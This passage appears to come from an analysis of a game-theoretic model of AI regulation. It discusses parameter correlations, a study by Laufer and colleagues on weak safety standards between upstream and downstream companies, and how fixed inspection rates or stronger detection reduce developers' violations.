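The analysis gives every combination equal weight, so these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. Some parameters are probably correlated. For example, a poorly funded regulator is likely to inspect rarely and use weak tests. Counting only the combinations in which inspection capacity and detection are both low, both middling or both high raises the share with universal violation only slightly, from 27% to 29%. A link between the fine and the gain from a violation could matter more, since both tend to be larger for large companies.

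Laufer and colleagues also varied several quantities at once. One grid covers 105,651 pairs of standards for the upstream and downstream companies, and another varies the standards together with the split of revenue. They used these grids to find the band of weak standards that backfire. But they kept the companies' costs fixed in both grids, so the results do not show how wide the band would be in an industry where safety is much cheaper for one company than for the other.

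A joint analysis should also change the structure of the model. In the table, regulators inspect less when violations fall. If a law instead fixes the inspection rate at the values in the fourth row, the regulator's reward no longer matters. Every developer then complies in 80% of the combinations and violates in the rest, which lowers the average violation rate from 60% to 20%. Raising detection from 40% to 80% in the original version reduces average violations by about as much, from 81% to 41%.
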